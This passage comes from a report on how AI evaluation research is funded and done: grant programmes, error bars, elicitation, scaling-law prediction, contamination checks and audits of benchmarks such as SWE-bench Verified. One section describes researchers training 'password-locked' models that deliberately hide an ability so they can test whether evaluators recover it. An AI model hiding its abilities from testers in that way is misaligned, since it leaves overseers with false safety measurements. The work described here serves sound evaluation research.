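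The targets become harder in stages. First, a team predicts how a model will do on specific problems. It might hold back some of the items in a test, study the model's performance on the others, and predict the result on the held-back items. The prediction has to be within 5% of the actual value. Next, the team predicts how a model will respond across a whole class of problems. Finally, it predicts which model will do best on a class, for example whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, is better at logical reasoning. DARPA wanted teams to use problems from existing evaluations where possible, so the work is almost entirely capability prediction. It planned two 18-month phases, starting in January 2025.

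DARPA's call gave no total for the programme, but *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), from the contractor Kitware, reports a $3.7 million contract for the software and testing needed to check the theorists' predictions. That is more than the largest confirmed grant from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call. Kitware will also generate difficult new test items, so the contract also funds some benchmark material.

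Researchers with modest ideas still had no obvious funder. DARPA excluded work that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice", which would rule out a study like the one by Seah and colleagues on how many times a tester should repeat each task. Such a study could save a testing team money within months, while mathematical guarantees about large language models may turn out to be impossible or too loose to use.

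Schmidt Sciences was open to more practical work. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects in February 2025 and described them all as seeking technical methods for testing and evaluating language models. The project titles in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* suggest a more mixed portfolio. About six projects will probably produce mainly knowledge about measurement. Two of these study contamination, one by looking for traces of test questions inside the model. Others combine results from many studies of model capabilities, make automatic scoring more robust, apply measurement theory to benchmark design, or use one kind of test to set an upper bound on risk.

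Another four projects might qualify, including one on elicitation and one on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and training. Four others sound like new suites or test environments, and the remaining 13 mostly concern defences, oversight and the behaviour of agents. If every project received an equal share, methodology research got between $2.2 million and $3.7 million, and new suites got about $1.5 million. A count based only on the announcement's description would have put the whole $10 million under methodology research. Descriptions can therefore exaggerate spending on methods, just as titles containing "benchmark" can exaggerate spending on suites.

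Small donors paid for computing. Laurence Aitchison of the University of Bristol and Desi Ivanova of the University of Oxford asked for up to $32,000 on Manifund, a website where individuals fund research projects. They pointed out that standard practice was to report scores without a margin of error. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the reported gaps between models.

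Aitchison and Ivanova's main idea was to estimate abilities that no single benchmark measures directly. The data show whether each model answered each question correctly. A mathematical word problem, for example, may need both reading comprehension and arithmetic. If models that fail one question also tend to fail certain others, the questions probably need some ability in common. Aitchison and Ivanova planned to fit a Bayesian statistical model to these patterns to estimate which abilities each question needs and which abilities each language model has, along with the uncertainty in both. They would then name the abilities by looking at the questions involved. They hoped to use the results to forecast capabilities, find smaller sets of informative questions and detect contamination.

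Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave the project its minimum of $18,500. The full request was $32,000, and the project's page describes no other grant. Nanda worried that testers might not adopt such a technical method and that collecting enough data would be expensive. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had recommended the project. It argued that the science of evaluation suits academics because much of it doesn't require the largest models, and it was surprised that funders weren't paying for more of it. A benchmark grant of $870,000, the median in Open Philanthropy's programme, is about 47 times the size of Nanda's.

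| Programme | Product asked for | Published sum | Share for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's initiative | New tests in two areas; tools and methods in another | None | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2025 list | Projects on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content | Over $5M | 0–18%, by title |
| METR's bounty | Tasks | Over $100,000 | None |
| UK AISI's evaluation fund | Tasks and scaffolds | £2.3M, if the contract covers the bounty | Scaffolds only |
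| SafeBench | Finished benchmarks | $250,000 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | $500,000 | None, apart from the later error bounty |
| DARPA's AI Quantified | Theory and evaluation methods | $3.7M for one contract | Nearly all |
| Schmidt Sciences' first round | Methods for testing and evaluating models | $10M | 22–37%, by title |
| Manifund project | Statistical model of capabilities | $18,500 | All |

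Schmidt Sciences appears on both sides of this table because it paid for SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks, and for its own programme, a call for research on methods. It also contributed to the AI Safety Fund. That the same funder got benchmarks from one programme and methods from the other suggests that a programme's terms influenced the result at least as much as the funder's preferences did.

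The programmes also drew on some of the same researchers. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton had a benchmark grant from Open Philanthropy and was among Schmidt Sciences' awardees. So was Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, as Adams (2025) reported in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences*. If a few laboratories do both kinds of work, a grant for one could take time from the other. But a team that has built a benchmark suite knows its weaknesses and may be better placed to study measurement afterwards. The grants alone can't show which effect was stronger.

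When Schmidt Sciences asked for proposals on evaluation methods, it found at least half a dozen worth funding, which suggests that researchers did have methodology projects to offer. It didn't say in its announcement how many good proposals it turned down.

### Salaries that grant lists leave out

Much methodology research never shows up in methodology grants because salaried staff do it alongside other work. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, an American research organisation, to develop and use evaluations for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of it was for METR, which describes its work as developing "testing and evaluation methodology". METR's share roughly equals the total of all fourteen confirmed grants from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call.

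Only part of the $17 million is spending on methods, since METR also builds tasks and tests models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists three lines of work. The one on capabilities includes finding better predictors of dangerous abilities and learning how benchmark scores relate to what models can do in the real world. The other two deal with assessing risk across the industry and measuring how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. The report doesn't break down METR's budget by line of work.

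Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an automatically written charity profile and a weak source, roughly puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million and its revenue at $13.6 million. If the budget is right and METR spent a quarter to a half of it on methodology research (the share is a guess), that was $2 million to $4 million in one year. All the methods projects in Schmidt Sciences' first round together received about as much.

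UK AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, according to *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), and its technical team had passed 30 by the Seoul summit that May, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Some of them built Inspect, the free testing software that the bounty required, which counts as infrastructure. Others tested new models. The institute has also published research on how limits on an agent's computing budget change its measured ability, a question about elicitation that an outside group would have needed a grant to study. If each of 30 people cost £150,000 a year and worked on methods a quarter of the time, the institute spent a little over £1 million a year on methodology research. The cost and the share of time are guesses, and the staff count is only a starting point because the team was growing quickly.

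Governments can also spend through contracts, which researchers who study grants may never look at. DSIT awarded the £2.3 million contract for the evaluation fund in October 2024 and published the notice almost a year later. In July 2025 it signed another contract, worth up to £5 million, for Rethink Priorities UK to support the institute with research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids but does not divide the contract's value between running tests and studying how to test.

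General support also makes methodology research hard to identify. Epoch AI lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for FrontierMath, its benchmark of research-level mathematics. A month later, the same funder gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in general support. Someone searching for benchmark grants would find the smaller award. The larger one could pay for statistical studies, benchmarks or work on the economics of AI, and the entry doesn't specify which.

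The gaps are wider for other employers. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology work with DARPA on AI Quantified, and researchers at AI companies study elicitation and statistics for their own models. None of these programmes' figures include their salaries or help in kind. METR acknowledges free model access and usage credits from several AI companies, and OpenAI gave Schmidt Sciences' grantees access to its models. For a project that consists mainly of running models thousands of times, such help could be worth more than the cash.

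Leaving out in-house work always understates total spending on methodology research. It understates the share spent on methods only if in-house teams devoted a larger part of their budgets to methods than outside funders did. As an invented example, suppose that funders gave $40 million in grants, 10% of it for methods, and that in-house teams spent another $40 million, 25% of it on methods. Counting only the grants would give $4 million and a share of 10%, when the true figures were $14 million and 17.5%. In-house teams also build suites. UK AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark of whether models can copy themselves, and METR has its own collection of tasks. Still, the traced grants from Open Philanthropy's call were at least 86% for new suites, so in-house teams could have exceeded that programme's share for methods without spending much of their time on them.

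In-house jobs may also explain why outside researchers sent in few methodology proposals, if that is what happened. Someone with the right training could take a salaried job, with models and computing provided, instead of applying for a grant. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, said that finding excellent researchers and engineers was the central constraint on its work, and that it has to compete with rapidly rising pay at AI companies. A university group hiring on a two-year grant would find it even harder to compete for the same people, even if no funder had ever paid for a benchmark.

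Work done inside a company can also be less useful to everyone else. A company that discovers its tests understate a model's abilities can correct its own procedure without telling other testers, whereas an academic with a grant normally has to publish. Total in-house spending, even if it were known, would therefore overstate how much methodology research was available to the field.

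## Experiments on elicitation, statistics and prediction

Companies publish some of their in-house methodology research, such as Anthropic's short guide to statistics, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller observed that AI researchers put the highest score in bold and often don't check whether the lead could be due to chance. Testers can fix this by applying mostly textbook statistics to existing scores. Studying elicitation and prediction requires experiments, and the findings hold under narrower conditions.

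### Error bars for a single score

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have written. A tester wants to know how the model would score on the whole pool. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that solves half of 40 tasks, the standard error is 7.9 points and the interval is 50% plus or minus 15.5 points.

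The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several questions wrong together, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. Miller borrows a correction from the social sciences:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

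Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs, with each pair counted in both orders. If a model does well on some groups and badly on others, most of the products are positive and the error grows.

On DROP, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points instead of 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow. The same problem could affect hacking suites such as Cybench, whose 40 tasks come from four competitions. If tasks from the same competition resemble each other, the simple formula understates the standard error.

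### Comparing two models on 40 tasks

Suppose model A solves 20 of 40 tasks and model B solves 24, so they score 50% and 60%. A tester who treats the two scores as independent gets a standard error for the difference of

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.079² + 0.077²) ≈ 0.111

The margin of error on B's 10-point lead is therefore about 22 points either way.

But both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task. If r is the correlation between their results, the standard error becomes

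√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With r = 0.5, the margin falls to about 15 points. Doubling the suite to 80 tasks without pairing would have achieved the same, but writing 40 more professional tasks costs much more than subtracting one set of scores from the other.

Even so, B's lead is smaller than the margin. The correlation would be about 0.5 if both models solved 17 tasks, neither solved 13, only B solved 7 and only A solved 3. Only the ten tasks that one model solved and the other didn't are evidence of which is better. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about a third of the time.

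These margins also assume that errors follow a bell curve. With 40 tasks this normal approximation is rough, and it fails for scores near 0% or 100%. For a model that solves all 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the model could fail a 41st. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a software package for small samples. It favours paired comparisons and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A suite of ten tasks, which Open Philanthropy's 2023 call would have accepted, falls below that cutoff.

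### How many tasks, and how many tries

Someone planning a benchmark can run the calculation backwards. In a simplified form of Miller's formula, the number of independent questions needed is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V/δ²

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance, from question to question, of the difference between the two models' scores. The z terms set the tolerance for error. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared bracket comes to about 7.8. V in the 40-task example is about 0.245, so a tester would need some 190 tasks to detect a 10-point difference reliably. Miller's own example, with different assumptions, takes 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000.

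That is reasonable advice for exam questions, but a funder who wants tasks that take a professional several hours can't follow it. The obvious alternative is to run each task several times. This averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, K tries per question reduce the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its single-try value. Two tries remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of tries can remove more than two thirds.

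Under this assumption, going from five tries to ten lowers the standard error by only 7%, which agrees with the small effect Seah and colleagues found experimentally on hacking tasks.

Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by turning down the randomness in a model's answers. With no randomness, a model that would have answered a true-or-false question correctly 51% of the time always gets it right, and one that would have answered correctly 49% of the time always gets it wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the smallest variance a tester can reach.

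A tester with results from several suites can also analyse them together in a hierarchical model, which assumes that performance on the suites is related and estimates from the data how closely. The model pulls a noisy result from a small suite towards the overall pattern and barely changes a precise result from a large one. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) used this method to compare classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, across many data sets. The method gave smaller errors than the usual practice of averaging the results on each data set separately.

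Aitchison and Ivanova's project on Manifund was meant to apply hierarchical models to language-model testing. They already had funding for their salaries and planned to use the large collection of benchmark results held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Apollo Research thought the project would be useful to a fair number of testers, even if it had less impact than the work on observational scaling laws described below. Someone later asked on the project's page whether it had produced any results, and the page shows no reply.

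### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

Error bars account for chance, but they don't show whether the model could have scored much higher with a better prompt or some extra training. This is difficult to study because nobody knows the highest score the model could reach. If a tester's best effort produces 60%, a better one might have produced 61% or 90%.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they knew how much there was to find. They proceeded in four steps:

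1. Choose a capable model and a much weaker one.
2. Train the capable model to answer at full strength when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weaker model's answers when it doesn't.
3. Without using the password, try to recover the hidden ability through further training.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when the password is present, which serves as the known ceiling.

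They did this for programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of what is wrong with a piece of code.

Training on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Explanations of faulty code were an exception, and the recovered performance remained far below the ceiling.

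When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its full ability, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

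If testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. This recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The same difficulty could arise with abilities that exceed what human experts can demonstrate, which are the ones that matter most for safety thresholds.

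A password is also an unusually clean way to hide an ability. In a toy experiment with very small models, those that learned to hide the ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. A real model's unused abilities may be harder to elicit than those in either group. In 2025, Coefficient Giving still listed as an open question whether fine-tuning can reliably correct for poor elicitation.

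The experiment leaves out tools and scaffolds, although these can matter a great deal. The crowdsourced elicitation project achieved its large gain on InterCode by improving the agent, but the team had no password and so no independent measure of the agent's maximum performance. The experiments by Seah and colleagues show how much each setting matters, but they also leave the maximum unknown. A natural next project would combine the two designs, using a hidden ability that takes an agent many steps to display.

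### Small choices of format

Scores also depend on details that testers rarely mention. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang who led Cybench) found several while testing many models at Scale AI for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their testing software normally stopped a model after 256 tokens, which cut some models off in the middle of their reasoning, so the team raised the limit to 1,000. The software also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a model could lose a mark for a correct answer in an unexpected format. A manual check of a sample of models found that this changed scores little.

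The team gave every model the same prompt, and some scores were lower than the developers had reported. Changing the prompt shifted the scores but left the general pattern between models intact. Even irrelevant information about the user can affect a model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated.

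A single standard prompt is a sensible choice for a leaderboard, where the aim is to treat models alike. It is a poor choice for testing against a safety threshold, because the tester needs each model's best performance, and different models may need different prompts to reach it.

### Predicting scores from other scores

To fit a scaling law, a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and draws a curve through the results. Few academics can afford this, and most families of open models come in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve.

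Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing public models rather than training new ones. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The scores were strongly correlated, so principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing many related measurements, could reduce them to a few numbers per model. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which alone accounted for nearly 80%, was roughly a weighted average of all the scores. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

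Two relationships then connect training computation to performance on a new task:

S = θ log C + ν

log(a/(1 − a)) = β·S + α

S stands for a model's components, C for its training computation and a for its accuracy on the new task. θ and ν vary between model families because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. β and α depend only on the task, so a researcher can estimate β and α from all the families at once, using dozens of data points instead of four or five. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve in which accuracy stays near zero for weak models, climbs quickly in the middle and levels off near 100%.

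To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks on which earlier researchers had reported seemingly sudden jumps in ability, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The curves predicted the larger models' accuracy well, and much better than training computation alone did. Some of these abilities had probably improved smoothly, but too few models had been tested to show it.

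They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to check them against future models. By September they had checked them against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up. For the strongest models the check was probably easy to pass, since an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top and almost any reasonable fit would predict a score close to 100%.

The results for agents interest safety testers more, but they rest on less evidence, just three predictions about two models. The method used the scores of weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. Programming ability carried a lot of weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, which fits the tasks they contain.

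Another limit is that the method predicts one score from a model's other scores, so a tester has to run the cheap benchmarks on the new model first. That can show whether an expensive test is worth running, but it can't predict a model's abilities before the model exists unless someone also estimates how efficiently its developer will use computation. Ruan and colleagues did not account for contamination, and they mostly used simple prompting, with little of the extra computation at the time of answering that newer models often depend on.

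### Rating what each question demands

A model's average score is a poor predictor of whether it will get a particular question right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating questions, each covering one kind of demand on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. One rubric rates how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised common ones.

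A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, and human raters checked the quality of its ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is below what the question demands.

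To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained a simple statistical program on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easily one could guess the answer. They judged the program by its AUROC, which is the chance that it rated a question the model got right as a more likely success than one the model got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones.

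| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama model | Word-based features |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same benchmarks and tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar material, fine-tuning a language model to make the predictions worked as well as using the ratings, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word-based method did no better than guessing.

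But the ratings lose much of their predictive power on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar material to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Most leading systems are now reasoning models, so o1's result is more relevant today.

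Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. Some benchmarks have demands that rarely occur in the others, and the collection has very few questions that the best models get wrong. If a model rarely fails even the hardest questions, researchers have little data on what makes it fail. They propose adding harder and more varied questions, for instance from Humanity's Last Exam.

*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to select small subsets of existing tests, so that testers can evaluate a model with less computing. The scales would be useful for this even if they predicted poorly on unfamiliar benchmarks, because the subset and the full test come from the same source.

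### Separating ability from memory

Contamination can let a model score well from memory. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021. They paid people to write similar problems without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k.

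The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so much of the effort went into matching the two sets. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. A further quality audit and a selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K left 1,205 problems. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people completed an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

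Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K problems, as one would expect if they had memorised some. This relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation.

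The two tests contain different questions, so a tester can't pair the results. For a model scoring around 70% on roughly 1,200 questions in each set, the margin of error on the gap is a little under 4 points. A drop of 8 points is hard to attribute to chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 for a single model could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that whole families of models dropped together.

Even contaminated models could solve new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters.

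*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models by comparing original GSM8K questions with altered versions. The gap in logical errors was largest for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at 6%, and was about 1% for GPT-4o. Two other small models did slightly better on the altered questions. Altering an existing question costs far less than commissioning a new one, but a model that has memorised the steps of a solution might still answer the altered version correctly.

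*DCR* (2025) proposes a contamination score for adjusting a model's accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a contamination score of 36.1% on GSM8K, so the adjustment reduces its accuracy by that proportion, from 59.5% to 38.0%. But a model of the same name showed a gap of only about 1% in the test with altered questions.

The two teams may have used different versions of Qwen, and they measured different things. Still, estimates of 1 point and more than 20 points would lead a tester to opposite conclusions about the same benchmark score. Phi-2's success on new problems also suggests that a model can have seen a question and still be able to solve it without remembering the answer. In that case, deducting points in proportion to contamination lowers the score too much. Methods for detecting contamination need testing on known cases, just as elicitation methods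 need testing on password-locked models.

### Why methods research needs benchmarks

All of these experiments started from tests that other people had built.

| Study | Employers or funders | Existing tests used | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Anthropic | DROP, RACE-H, MGSM | None |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit; University of Cambridge | APPS, MBPP, MATH, MMLU | Code explanations derived from the programming problems |
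| Ruan and colleagues | Gifts from Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Meta, IBM and others; Canadian public funds | Standard question sets, tasks from BIG-Bench, two agent suites | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Universities, Microsoft Research Asia, Educational Testing Service | 20 benchmarks | None |
| Zhang, Da and colleagues | Scale AI | GSM8K | 1,205 problems |

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge private gifts and Canadian public grants. The gifts show that some of Open Philanthropy's money reached methodology research, possibly by a route other than its 2023 calls. Hashimoto's grant from the benchmark call dates from May 2024, the month the first version of the scaling paper appeared, so it is unlikely to have paid for much of the work. The three leaders of the Cambridge benchmark grant, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke, all co-wrote *General Scales*. This shows a team working on benchmarks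 and evaluation methods at the same time, though it doesn't prove that the grant paid for the scales.

The two kinds of funding are therefore partly complementary. Methodologists study benchmarks, and their findings make the scores more useful. Ruan and colleagues say their project would not have been possible without open resources including the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public table of scores) and the software used to produce such tables. The method in *General Scales* would predict better if its training data included harder questions. If a funder had stopped paying for benchmarks in 2023 and spent everything on methods, methodologists would have been left studying tests that the best models had nearly mastered.

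The argument has limits, though, because most of the tests in the table are older than Open Philanthropy's first benchmark call. These studies therefore didn't depend on the surge of new suites. The newer suites were more useful to later work, such as the re-runs of Cybench by Seah and colleagues. Methods research seems to lag benchmarks by a year or more, and a funder could have supported much of it in 2023 with the material already available. Many of the suggestions in *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a shared document for newcomers to the field, also need no new suite. One is to apply more statistics to existing question sets.

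Benchmarks also differ in how useful they are for research on evaluation methods. A paired comparison of two models requires their results on each question, or at least the correlation between those results, and hierarchical models and demand ratings require the same detail. If a benchmark's makers publish only average scores, researchers can use none of these methods on it, however good its tasks are. Funders could require every benchmark grantee to release results for each task and each attempt, keeping the tasks themselves private where necessary. This would add little to the cost of a grant and would give methodologists much more data.

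## Audits of published benchmarks

A methodologist who reuses a benchmark relies on its answer key and scoring rule. Several of the most widely used benchmarks turned out to contain wrong answers, unfair tests or tasks an agent could pass without doing the work. These faults resulted from weak methodology, but ordinary checking would have caught many of them, so they aren't evidence that funders should have moved money from benchmarks to methodology research.

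### What benchmark developers report

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks, mostly well-known ones, against 46 criteria drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. At least two team members assessed each benchmark's paper, website and code, and awarded 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. The team treated an average of 10 as reasonably good.

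The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers working code and protection against contamination. For 14 of them, the developers neither repeated their runs nor reported any uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, another set of exam-style questions, scored 11.0. Companies reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

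Every criterion had equal weight, so naming a contact person counted as much as validating the scoring rule. Reuel and colleagues did not judge whether each benchmark measures what it is meant to, because they thought that would take experts in each field. A benchmark with a low score is therefore poorly documented or hard to reproduce, but its results could still be right.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined construct validity in a much larger sample. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one expert answered a fixed set of questions about how the developers had defined the ability they were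 testing, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of validity, which could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Most papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

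Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed took some of their tasks from data that was easy to get. One example they give is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

The two reviews differ considerably on statistical practice. In *BetterBench*, 10 of 24 benchmarks (42%) had repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty, compared with 16.0% in the larger review. Popular benchmarks may be better than average, but *BetterBench* also gave credit for repeated runs alone.

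Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Neither review compared benchmarks by source of funding, so neither can show whether better-funded teams built better benchmarks.

### How a correct repair fails the test

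A faulty scoring rule makes a benchmark's scores wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, which uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A human developer had already fixed each problem, and the project had tests to check the fix. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade models. The model gets the original problem report and the unrepaired code, but not the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the tests for the rest of the code still do.

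OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. In one problem, a user asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of programs but ignores type hints, the notes a programmer writes to state that a value is, for instance, a piece of text. The human developer's repair added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the problem report never mentions it.

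Suppose a model writes a correct repair but names its function `read_hint`. The test file imports `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist in the model's code, so the test run stops with an error before checking any diagrams and the model fails. The human developer's tests were a reasonable check on one particular repair, but they don't work for every other way of solving the problem.

Tests can also check for fixes that the problem description doesn't mention. In another problem, the original developer had repaired three faults in a mathematical function at once, but the benchmark's description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

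In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems to remove faulty ones, with three people reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the audited problems and covered unstated requirements in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

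The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, and comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown largely reflected a ceiling in the test, so it was weak evidence that AI progress was levelling off.

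Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score on the full benchmark. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, and Google's did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the combined effect of strict tests and contamination on any model's score is unknown.

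Loose tests also inflate scores. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review AI-written repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. They came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 problems. A maintainer may reject a working repair because it is badly written, so not every rejection means a test was faulty. Still, the rejections show that a pass is weaker evidence of useful work than it appears.

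Epoch AI had earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low". It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Scoring well without doing the work

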